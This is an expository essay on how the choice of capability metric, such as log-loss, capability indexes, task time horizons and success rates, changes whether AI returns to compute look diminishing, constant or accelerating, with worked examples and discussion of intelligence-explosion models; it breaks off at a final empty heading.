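# How the Choice of Capability Metric Changes the Apparent Returns to Compute in AI

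## Compute, capability and the question of diminishing returns

Artificial intelligence systems generally improve when trained with more computing power. The returns to compute are the increase in some measure of capability that accompanies a given increase in computing power, stated per unit or per doubling. Whether those returns are shrinking, steady or growing affects how much companies should spend on training, and matters even more for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Capability has no agreed unit. Researchers measure it by the accuracy of text prediction, test scores, ratings from head-to-head contests, the length of the tasks a system can finish and the money it earns, and the curves for the same models differ in shape from one measure to another.

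### Training and effective compute

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. He regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. The standard score for pretraining is log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next, so a lower score is better.

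In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants during this stage, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it at all. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. Anyone who saw only the loss figures would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

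Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A rule of thumb for pretraining is $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the trained model takes further operations, called inference compute, and a finding about the returns to one kind of compute may not hold for the other.

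Capability depends on training methods as well as the number of operations, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. If methods are four times as efficient as they were in a reference year, a run of 10²⁴ operations amounts to 4 × 10²⁴ effective operations.

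To estimate the gain from better algorithms, Ho and colleagues collected published or newly computed scores on standard collections of text for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which log-loss falls as parameters and data grow, and each parameter and token counts for exponentially more each year. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly five to fourteen months). At that pace, it would halve fifteen times in ten years, falling by a factor of about 33,000. Growth in raw compute contributed even more than algorithms did. An earlier estimate, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) repeats, attributes seven orders of magnitude over ten years to raw compute and more than four to algorithms.

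The multiplier is less certain than those figures make it seem. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* indicate that improvements equally helpful at every scale account for only a minor share of the total gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Comparing old and new methods on small runs would then give a different effective compute than comparing them on large runs. Ho and colleagues also leave out everything after pretraining, so their eight-month figure applies to text prediction, not to capability in general.

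### Recalcitrance and reinvestment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate about diminishing returns its best-known formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Optimization power, $O$, is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance, $R$, is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence, $I$, by one more unit.

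*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) models a system that supplies part of the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, while human researchers supply a constant amount, so that $O = \alpha I + \beta$. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the growth rate levels off at a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall's claim that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance is not quite right. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Bostrom on a trajectory that runs to infinity after 18 months, where he comments that recalcitrance would stop being constant as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner.

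Benthall's other objection, that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, is harder to answer. MIRI replied that Bostrom meant the equations "for illustration only" and called one-dimensional intelligence a simplification. Bostrom also remarked that if someone established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, nobody would have any idea what it could do. This is a fair defence of the book, whose argument is qualitative, but it does not help anyone who wants to know whether recalcitrance is rising.

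Whether a system's recalcitrance is constant or rising can depend on the unit used to measure intelligence. A system with constant recalcitrance that supplies all of its own effort, in proportion to its intelligence, might have intelligence levels of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, with its effort also doubling each year. If intelligence is counted in doublings, the same levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The system then gains one unit a year from an effort that doubles every year, so its recalcitrance doubles every year. Both descriptions of the same system satisfy Bostrom's equation.

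In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the matter as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much more cognitive work an AI gains when it spends cognitive work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He introduced the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, which depended on $k$, the average number of neutrons that came from the fissions one neutron caused. The neutron level doubled every two minutes at $k$ = 1.0006, and the reaction would have died out if $k$ had been below one.

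The corresponding possibilities for AI are a "fizzle", a "combustion" and an "explosion". In the fizzle, exponentially more computing produces only linear gains, so cognitive work $w$ yields only $\log(w)$. Reinvesting that yield adds very little, and the process soon stalls. In the combustion, returns are slightly above break-even, much as they have been for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually. The case for the explosion rests partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in cognition did not seem to require exponentially more selection.

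Unlike neutrons, intelligence has no obvious unit to count. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the key premise, that an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This premise has a definite meaning only if δ is the same amount at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, but he sets that definition aside here because it does not correspond closely to anything in the historical record. He instead uses a deliberately loose description, the "smartish stuff coming out of brains".

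The evidence is therefore measured in different units. Exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program roughly linear gains in Elo, a rating in which a given gap between two players always implies the same odds of winning. Spending on chip research and the chips' operations per second have both grown exponentially. The number of scientific papers is multiplying, but by some accounts the pace of real change is not. Yudkowsky reads these cases as compatible facts about different parts of one complicated growth function, which probably explains some of the variation. But Elo points, operations per second and paper counts have no common scale, so some of the variation may come from the choice of metric.

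### Three horizontal axes

The choice of horizontal axis also affects how returns to compute appear. If a test score rises by five points with every tenfold increase in training compute, the relationship is log-linear, meaning that equal multiplications of compute produce equal gains in score. The curve flattens severely when plotted against raw compute, because going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations adds five points for 9 × 10²⁴ more operations, and the next five points require ten times as many. The same data form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. An analyst could correctly describe the returns as sharply diminishing on the first axis or constant on the second.

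When the score is plotted against calendar time, the shape of the curve also depends on how quickly developers increase compute. If they increase it tenfold every two years, the hypothetical score rises by a steady 2.5 points a year. If their budgets stop growing, the line goes flat, even though a tenfold increase in compute would still add 5 points.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For example, an error measure that halves with every tenfold increase in compute follows a power law. Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. For that error measure it is about −0.3, since 1% more compute lowers the error by about 0.3%. Elasticity is constant along a power law, but for a log-linear score it shrinks as the score rises, because a five-point gain is a smaller percentage of a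 higher score.

Elasticities are popular in models of an intelligence explosion partly because they avoid some problems with units. Switching from minutes to hours, for example, does not change an elasticity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds such a model around a level of AI technology that "has no natural units". Replacing that level with its square would halve both the elasticity of research efficiency with respect to technology and the parameter for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio of the two would stay the same, and Tadepalli estimates ratios of this sort. The method still needs observable proxies for efficiency and capability, so the choice of measure matters again when the model is applied to data.

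### Why a trend over time is not a return to compute

Most published charts of AI progress have time on the horizontal axis. Over time, developers spend more on training, each dollar buys more operations, and each operation achieves more, so the trend in these charts combines all three effects. Effective compute is the product of spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs.

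Suppose that spending on training doubles every year, hardware operations per dollar double every two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the pace estimated by Ho and colleagues. Effective compute then doubles 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 times a year. If a capability score rises by six points a year, the return is two points per doubling of effective compute. Someone who looked only at training compute, which doubles 1.5 times a year, would report four points per doubling and overstate the return by a factor of two. To address this, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, combines its capability trend with data on each model's training compute to estimate how much of the gain came from compute and how much from software.

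OpenAI published the pretraining scores of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. These rates are measured against release date, so larger training runs could produce the acceleration with no change in the return to compute, and so could better algorithms. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Converting a slope per year into a return per doubling of compute requires knowing how much compute went into each model.

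Yudkowsky made a related point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling time depends on engineers' work rather than calendar time, so faster engineers should shorten it. Similarly, if AI systems take over more of AI research, the yearly trend from a period of human research becomes a poor guide to the next period, even if the difficulty of each further improvement follows the same pattern as before.

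### One set of models, two curves

The same models, plotted against the same horizontal axis, can appear to improve steadily or at an increasing rate depending on the metric on the vertical axis. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score, fitted statistically to its results on many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Plotted by release date, the best index scores lie close to a straight line with one bend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the bend to April 2024, after which the scores rose almost twice as fast. The time horizon of leading models, by contrast, has doubled every four to seven months, according to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses. At one doubling every six months, a horizon of one hour becomes sixteen hours in two years,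 while the index rises by about as much in the second year as in the first.

The two measures rank the models in roughly the same order, and some of the timing matches too, since both rose faster in 2024. But they give different sizes for the improvements between models, and recalcitrance depends on those sizes. If the effort going into AI doubled every six months over the same two years, recalcitrance rose sixteenfold with the index as $I$ in Bostrom's equation, but did not rise at all with the time horizon as $I$.

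## How a change of scale changes the shape of a curve

Anyone who says that returns to compute are diminishing is comparing the sizes of successive improvements. This comparison makes sense only on a scale where the size of the difference between two scores is meaningful, and many useful scales only show which score is better.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) argues that there are several kinds of measurement, and classifies scales by how freely one can relabel their values while the scales still serve their purpose. It was a reply to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which spent years in the 1930s debating whether human sensation can be measured and failed to agree.

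An ordinal scale shows only the order of the things it measures. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, gives harder minerals higher numbers, but any other increasing set of numbers would work equally well. Replacing one such set with another is called a monotone rescaling, and it keeps the order but may change the spacing.

On an interval scale, such as Centigrade or Fahrenheit, equal differences also represent equal amounts. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F, so the two steps are equal on both scales. Ratios are not preserved, because the zero of each scale is set by convention. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The only permitted relabelling is $x' = ax + b$, which changes the size of the unit and the position of the zero.

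A ratio scale has a true zero, and its values may be relabelled only by multiplying them all by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. Temperature measured from absolute zero is on a ratio scale. Warming a body from 10 to 20 °C raises its temperature from about 283 to 293 kelvin, an increase of 3.5%.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's rule as using only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate scale replaces another. By this rule, an ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. A claim of diminishing returns requires an interval scale because it compares differences. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, and so does an elasticity, because adding a constant to every score changes all the percentages. For example, in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers built an index of mathematical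 ability and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher. If they had chosen 30 and 50, it would have been 67% higher.

Compute, measured as a count of operations, is on a ratio scale. A count of correct answers is also on a ratio scale when it is used only as a count. But people usually use it to measure the ability behind the answers, and Stevens placed measures of intelligence among the ordinal scales "which try to approximate interval scales".

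The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* explains how a benchmark's designers can unintentionally distort the spacing of its scale. FrontierMath has 300 mathematics problems, so a gain of 20 percentage points means solving 60 more. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require. Packing many problems into one band of difficulty stretches that part of the scale. The essay concludes that such scores can roughly rank models and record milestones, but the shape of the curve is poor evidence about the pace of progress.

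### Straightening and bending a curve

Suppose that a score equals the square root of compute, so that models using 1, 4, 9 and 16 units of compute score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Returns per unit of compute diminish, because the first extra point takes three more units, the next takes five and the next takes seven. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, and returns are now constant. Cubing them gives 1, 8, 27 and 64, and returns increase. The models rank in the same order on all three scales.

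The same trick works for any score that keeps rising with compute. Relabel each score with the amount of compute needed to reach it, and the curve becomes a straight line. Take the logarithm of that amount and the curve is log-linear; take its square and the curve bends upwards. In calculus, if $P(C)$ is the score at compute $C$ and $f$ is the rescaling, the curvature of the new curve is

$$\frac{d^2}{dC^2} f(P(C)) = f'(P)\,P'' + f''(P)\,(P')^2$$

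With diminishing returns, $P''$ is negative. Since $f$ preserves order, $f'$ is positive, so the first term bends the curve downward. The second term bends it upward whenever $f$ stretches the top of the scale relative to the bottom. If $f$ stretches the top enough, the second term is larger than the first and the curve bends upward overall.

Research on American schools faced this problem well before AI research did. Earlier studies had found that the gap between the test scores of black and white children grows in the first years of school. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2013) applied order-preserving transformations to reading scores from two surveys that followed children over time. Plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap in one survey and greatly reduced that growth in the other.

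In an invented example, two children score 40 and 50 in kindergarten, then 70 and 85 in third grade, so the gap widens from 10 points to 15. On a logarithmic scale the gap narrows, because 50 is 25% above 40 but 85 is only 21% above 70. Bond and Lang later wrote that the order of scores alone barely constrains the trend, since the data are compatible with both a small gap that declines and a gap that starts at zero and grows.

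Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, took their units from outside the test. They replaced each score in each grade with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually received. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the Black–White gap changed through seventh grade, and socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap. These results depend on the outcome chosen, because a scale tied to later earnings could space the same scores differently.

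### One invented series on four scales

The following table uses invented numbers for four models that perform tasks with many steps. Each model has a hundred times the training compute of the one before and half the chance of an error at each step. Errors are independent, and a single error makes the task fail.

| Training compute (first model = 1) | Error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Nines of reliability per step | 50% horizon |
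|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 2.0 | 69 steps |
| 100 | 0.5% | 61% | 2.3 | 138 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 78% | 2.6 | 277 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125% | 88% | 2.9 | 554 steps |

If $\varepsilon$ is the error per step, the probability of success on the task is $(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$, the number of nines is $-\log_{10}\varepsilon$, and the horizon is the number of steps $n$ at which $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ equals one half. Anyone with one of these columns could calculate the others. The assumed pace of improvement is also plausible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a standard scaling law that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

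The success rate shows diminishing returns when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with successive hundredfold increases adding 24, 17 and then 10 percentage points. The number of nines rises by 0.3 with each hundredfold increase. The horizon accelerates, gaining 69, 139 and then 277 steps over the same increases.

Even the success rate can accelerate. On a task of 1,000 steps, the four models would succeed about 0.004%, 0.7%, 8% and 29% of the time, so each hundredfold increase in compute would bring a larger gain than the one before.

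Plotted against raw compute, the horizon grows more and more slowly. The first improvement takes 99 units of compute and adds 69 steps, or about 0.7 steps per unit. The next takes 9,900 units and adds 139 steps, or about 0.014 per unit, and the last adds only about 0.0003 per unit. The horizon follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.15. Any power law with an exponent between zero and one curves upwards when plotted against the logarithm of compute but flattens when plotted against compute itself.

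Epoch AI had to choose a scale before it could test whether progress had sped up. Its researchers took the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals counts as constant progress. On the original scale, steady doubling would have counted as acceleration. Even on the log scale, they found strong evidence of acceleration. One of the curves they fitted to the logged horizon was an exponential, which means double-exponential growth in the horizon itself.

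### Meek and mighty metrics

Rescaling also affects predictions about whether small developers will catch up with large ones. Suppose that a leading developer increases its spending on training every year while a smaller one keeps its budget flat. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve for both, so their effective compute grows exponentially, but the leader's grows by a larger factor each year. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the capability gap between them eventually closes depends on the metric.

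They consider any metric $P(C)$ that is a differentiable function of effective compute and never falls as compute rises. Let the leader's compute grow by a factor $b$ each year and the smaller developer's by $a$, with both starting from $C_0$. The metric is "meek" if

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

for every $b > a > 1$ and every $C_0$. Otherwise it is "mighty". The name comes from an earlier argument by some of the same researchers that meek models, those trained on a fixed budget, would inherit the earth. On a mighty metric the gap may grow for ever or merely settle at a constant size.

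Every bounded metric is meek. If a score can approach some ceiling but never pass it, both developers' scores approach that ceiling as their compute grows without limit, so the gap between them approaches zero. The smaller developer takes longer to get close. This holds even if the ceiling is below 100%, and no matter how much faster the leader's compute grows.

For unbounded metrics the boundary lies at $\log \log C$. If a score rises with $\log C$, the gap after $t$ years is $t(\log b - \log a)$, which widens every year. If it rises with $\log \log C$, the gap settles at $\log(\log b / \log a)$. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded metric is meek exactly when

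$$\lim_{C \to \infty} \frac{P(C)}{\log \log C} = 0$$

provided that its slope against $\log \log C$ eventually only rises or only falls.

When two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the leader's compute ends up close to a fixed power of the smaller developer's, apart from a constant factor. The double logarithm rises by the same amount each time compute is squared, as from 10¹² to 10²⁴ and then to 10⁴⁸ operations, so the gap between the developers becomes roughly constant on that scale. This explains the boundary, since an unbounded metric must grow more slowly than the double logarithm for the gap to close. A log-linear score grows much too fast, even though its returns per unit of raw compute diminish severely, so diminishing returns do not guarantee that small developers catch up.

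In the invented table, the success rate is meek, while nines and the horizon are mighty. Converting the success rate to nines stretches the small range just below 100% into an infinite one. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours of work and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Since the code cannot be more than 100% right, extra compute eventually makes almost no difference to her. Her colleague wants an agent that can finish the longest possible task within a tolerable error rate, and he keeps benefiting from larger models.

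The results don't depend much on how compute grows. A metric that is meek under exponential growth is also meek if both developers' compute grows as a power of time, although convergence takes longer. A metric with no upper limit is not necessarily mighty, because the definition depends on the curve the metric actually follows. Elo has no built-in upper limit, but in some board games a program's Elo rating levels off as it gets more inference compute, so Elo is meek with respect to inference compute in those games.

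### One trend with two outcomes

Fogelson and colleagues also apply the idea to METR's data. They assume that the 50% time horizon doubles every seven months and reached one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025. They also assume that the 50% horizon is always five times as long as the 80% horizon, which lets them calculate the chance of success on a task of any length. The leader and the smaller developer both start at GPT-4, in March 2023. Each year, hardware efficiency improves 1.36-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold for both, while the leader also triples its investment, so the smaller developer follows the same path at about 0.55 times the speed.

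With these constants, the leader's advantage on a one-hour task peaks at about 34 percentage points in the autumn of 2026, then shrinks to less than a tenth of a point by 2040. On a four-hour task, it peaks higher and later, at about 47 points around the start of 2028. The gap in time horizon never shrinks, and grows from under six hours in the autumn of 2026 to more than 5,000 years of round-the-clock work by 2040. Fogelson and colleagues call the curves stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and nobody should take the 5,000 years literally. The shrinking advantage and the growing gap both follow from a single assumed trend, so we could not tell which is right by collecting more data on that trend.

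On a meek metric, the success gap can widen in the leader's favor for years before it begins to close, so a widening gap today is not enough to identify which kind of metric it is.

Governments that restrict chip exports need to know whether the capability they worry about is bounded. If it is, the restrictions delay a rival that still benefits from some progress in hardware and algorithms, but if it is unbounded, the restrictions can keep the rival behind indefinitely.

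### What no rescaling can change

By definition, a change of scale keeps the models in the same order. It also doesn't change the compute needed to reach a given level. In the invented table, matching the third model takes 10,000 units of compute whether its level is written as 78% success, 2.6 nines or 277 steps. For a dangerous capability, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, the compute needed to reach a given level may be the most useful number.

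A change of scale also leaves time lags unchanged, for the same reason. In the METR example, the smaller developer takes about nine years to reach the level the leader reached in five, and about eighteen to reach the level the leader reached in ten. Its lag in years keeps growing, even on the success rates where the gap in percentage points vanishes.

When the scale changes, the factor by which an algorithmic improvement cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability also stays the same. This factor can differ between levels, so a full description gives one for each level, but doing so doesn't require a unit of capability.

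Sudden bends are less affected by changes of scale than gradual curvature is. A smooth rescaling with a positive slope multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same number, so their ratio does not change. The April 2024 bend in Epoch AI's index would therefore remain after any such rescaling. A rescaling with its own bend at exactly the index score where the April 2024 bend occurs could still create or remove it, and a test that switches from one kind of task to another at that score might have the same effect.

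Rescaling can convert one metric into another only if both rank the models in the same order. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes two Gemini 3 models tested on FrontierMath. One appeared to solve about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20% of those in the hardest, while the other solved about 60% and 5%. The easier tiers and the hardest tier rank the two models in opposite orders, so no rescaling converts one set of scores into the other.

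A change of scale also cannot convert pretraining loss into a capability index, because the two can rank models differently. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates figures from Kaplan's article, with scores on a capability index called AECI. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, at about 0.876 against 0.902, but scores 137 on the index against o3's 149. GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 but have the same loss, about 0.904, so no relabelling of the loss scale could give them different values.

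## Log-loss: steady laws and shrinking gains

As compute grows, log-loss improves more steadily than any other measure of a language model. Its curve also appears to show clear diminishing returns, but how steeply they diminish depends on a constant that is hard to estimate.

### From probabilities to compressed files

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates log-loss, which OpenAI's charts label log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every other token, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

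Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, and the log-loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of log-loss, here 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the two values are 1 and 3, and the log-loss is 2 bits per token.

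Those bits correspond to storage space, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and anyone with the same model can decode the result. The two tokens above therefore take 4 bits. If they total eight characters, they fill 8 bytes of an ordinary text file, so they compress to 0.5 bits per byte, a sixteenth of their original size.

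Bits per byte is the safest of these units for comparing models, because different models split text into tokens differently. Another model might treat the same eight characters as a single token and give it a probability of 1/16. Its log-loss of 2.77 and perplexity of 16 look much worse, but it predicts the text equally well, and its loss is also 0.5 bits per byte.

### A power law with a floor

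The online textbook *Scaling Laws* describes log-loss as a remarkably smooth function of parameters, data and compute. With logarithms on both axes, the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve and use it to plan a training run that will take a year.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave the first influential version of this law. In its fit, log-loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 when developers divide the compute well between parameters and data. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, however large the model already is. The paper acknowledges that this cannot continue forever, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero.

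Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind included that limit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and everything above it is the reducible loss. Their best-known fit has $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. The results showed that developers had been building models too large for their data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about as much compute.

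To find the returns to compute, substitute $C = 6ND$ and choose the split between $N$ and $D$ that minimises the loss. The best $N$ then grows as $C^{b/(a+b)}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{a/(a+b)}$, so both terms shrink at the same rate and

$$L - E \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

With Hoffmann's exponents, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.154. The best way to use ten times the compute is to train a model with about 2.8 times the parameters on 3.5 times the data, which reduces the reducible loss by 30%. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The following table applies the equation to five sizes of training run.

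| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total log-loss | Fall from the row above | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.449 | 2.139 | – | 8.5 |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 2.005 | 0.134 | 7.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 | 0.094 | 6.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 | 0.066 | 6.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 | 0.046 | 6.0 |

Total loss shows diminishing returns even against the logarithm of compute, since each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by only 70% as much as the one before. The returns diminish far more sharply against raw compute. The increase in the last row improves loss by half as much as the increase in the third row, but takes a hundred times as many extra operations.

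Subtracting the floor leaves the reducible loss, which falls by the same 30% in every row. It forms a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, with a constant elasticity of −0.154. The elasticity of total loss shrinks from about −0.018 at 10²⁴ operations to −0.009 at 10²⁶. An analyst could correctly report that returns halved over that range if they used total loss, or that returns did not change if they used reducible loss.

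The choice of loss measure also determines whether small developers catch up, in the sense used by Fogelson and colleagues. They do on total loss, because the floor limits how far the leader can improve. The negative logarithm of reducible loss has no upper bound and rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so on that scale the leader keeps pulling away.

### Why the floor is hard to find

Researchers cannot observe $E$, so they infer it from how quickly the curve flattens, and small errors in the measured losses change the estimate a lot. Suppose the first three rows of the table were measurements. Three losses at equal ratios of compute are just enough to determine a floor and an exponent, and these three give the original 1.69 and 0.154. If the middle loss were 2.010 instead of 2.005, an error of 0.25%, the calculated floor would be 1.58. An equal error in the other direction would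 give 1.75. The reducible loss left at 10²⁴ operations would be 0.33 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

A real fit uses many more models, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published charts, fitted the same equation again and got a floor of about 1.82. The original fit predicts a loss of 1.80 for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, which is below that floor. The two curves are close together within the range of the experiments, so the difference may not matter to a developer planning the next training run, but it matters a great deal for estimating how much improvement is left.

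Even a precise estimate of $E$ would apply only to one body of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. It also may not equal the true unpredictability of that text, because $E$ is the limit that a particular kind of model approaches as it grows, and a better design might have a lower limit.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

Leading companies rarely publish their models' losses, but in November 2026 Pachocki released figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on OpenAI's own code that had been held out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

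These numbers are small because code is repetitive. A log-loss of 0.99 means the correct token gets an average probability (a geometric mean) of 37%, and a log-loss of 0.76 means 47%. Used as a compressor, GPT-4 would store a million tokens of this code in about 164 kilobytes, and the later model in about 137, if both split the text into tokens the same way.

Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight segments to the series, with a break in February 2026. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the acceleration as fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

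No smooth rescaling, such as taking exponentials or subtracting a floor, would remove this break, so something changed in the models or the measurement.

A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that public information accounts for most of it. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. Outside estimates put a large run at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for another. gw offers this as the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

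Anthropic's figures, which came out ten days after METR's analysis, give gw's account some support. According to Techkoll, METR added an update saying that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggested that part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI's stall produced much of the bend, the steep part of its curve includes some catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. But catching up at OpenAI cannot explain any acceleration at Anthropic.

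The bend in log-loss in early 2026 does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own capability index. Growth in Epoch's index had sped up in April 2024, while the loss of OpenAI's models was still nearly flat. To explain this, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Their research note of 5 December was, according to METR, less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Log-loss measures one prediction at a time, but on a benchmark a model may write pages of reasoning before it answers. Getting better at using those pages could raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves, as at OpenAI before 2026. If the balance of progress then shifted towards pretraining, the loss could bend without any bend in the indexes.

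### Could the bend be an artefact?

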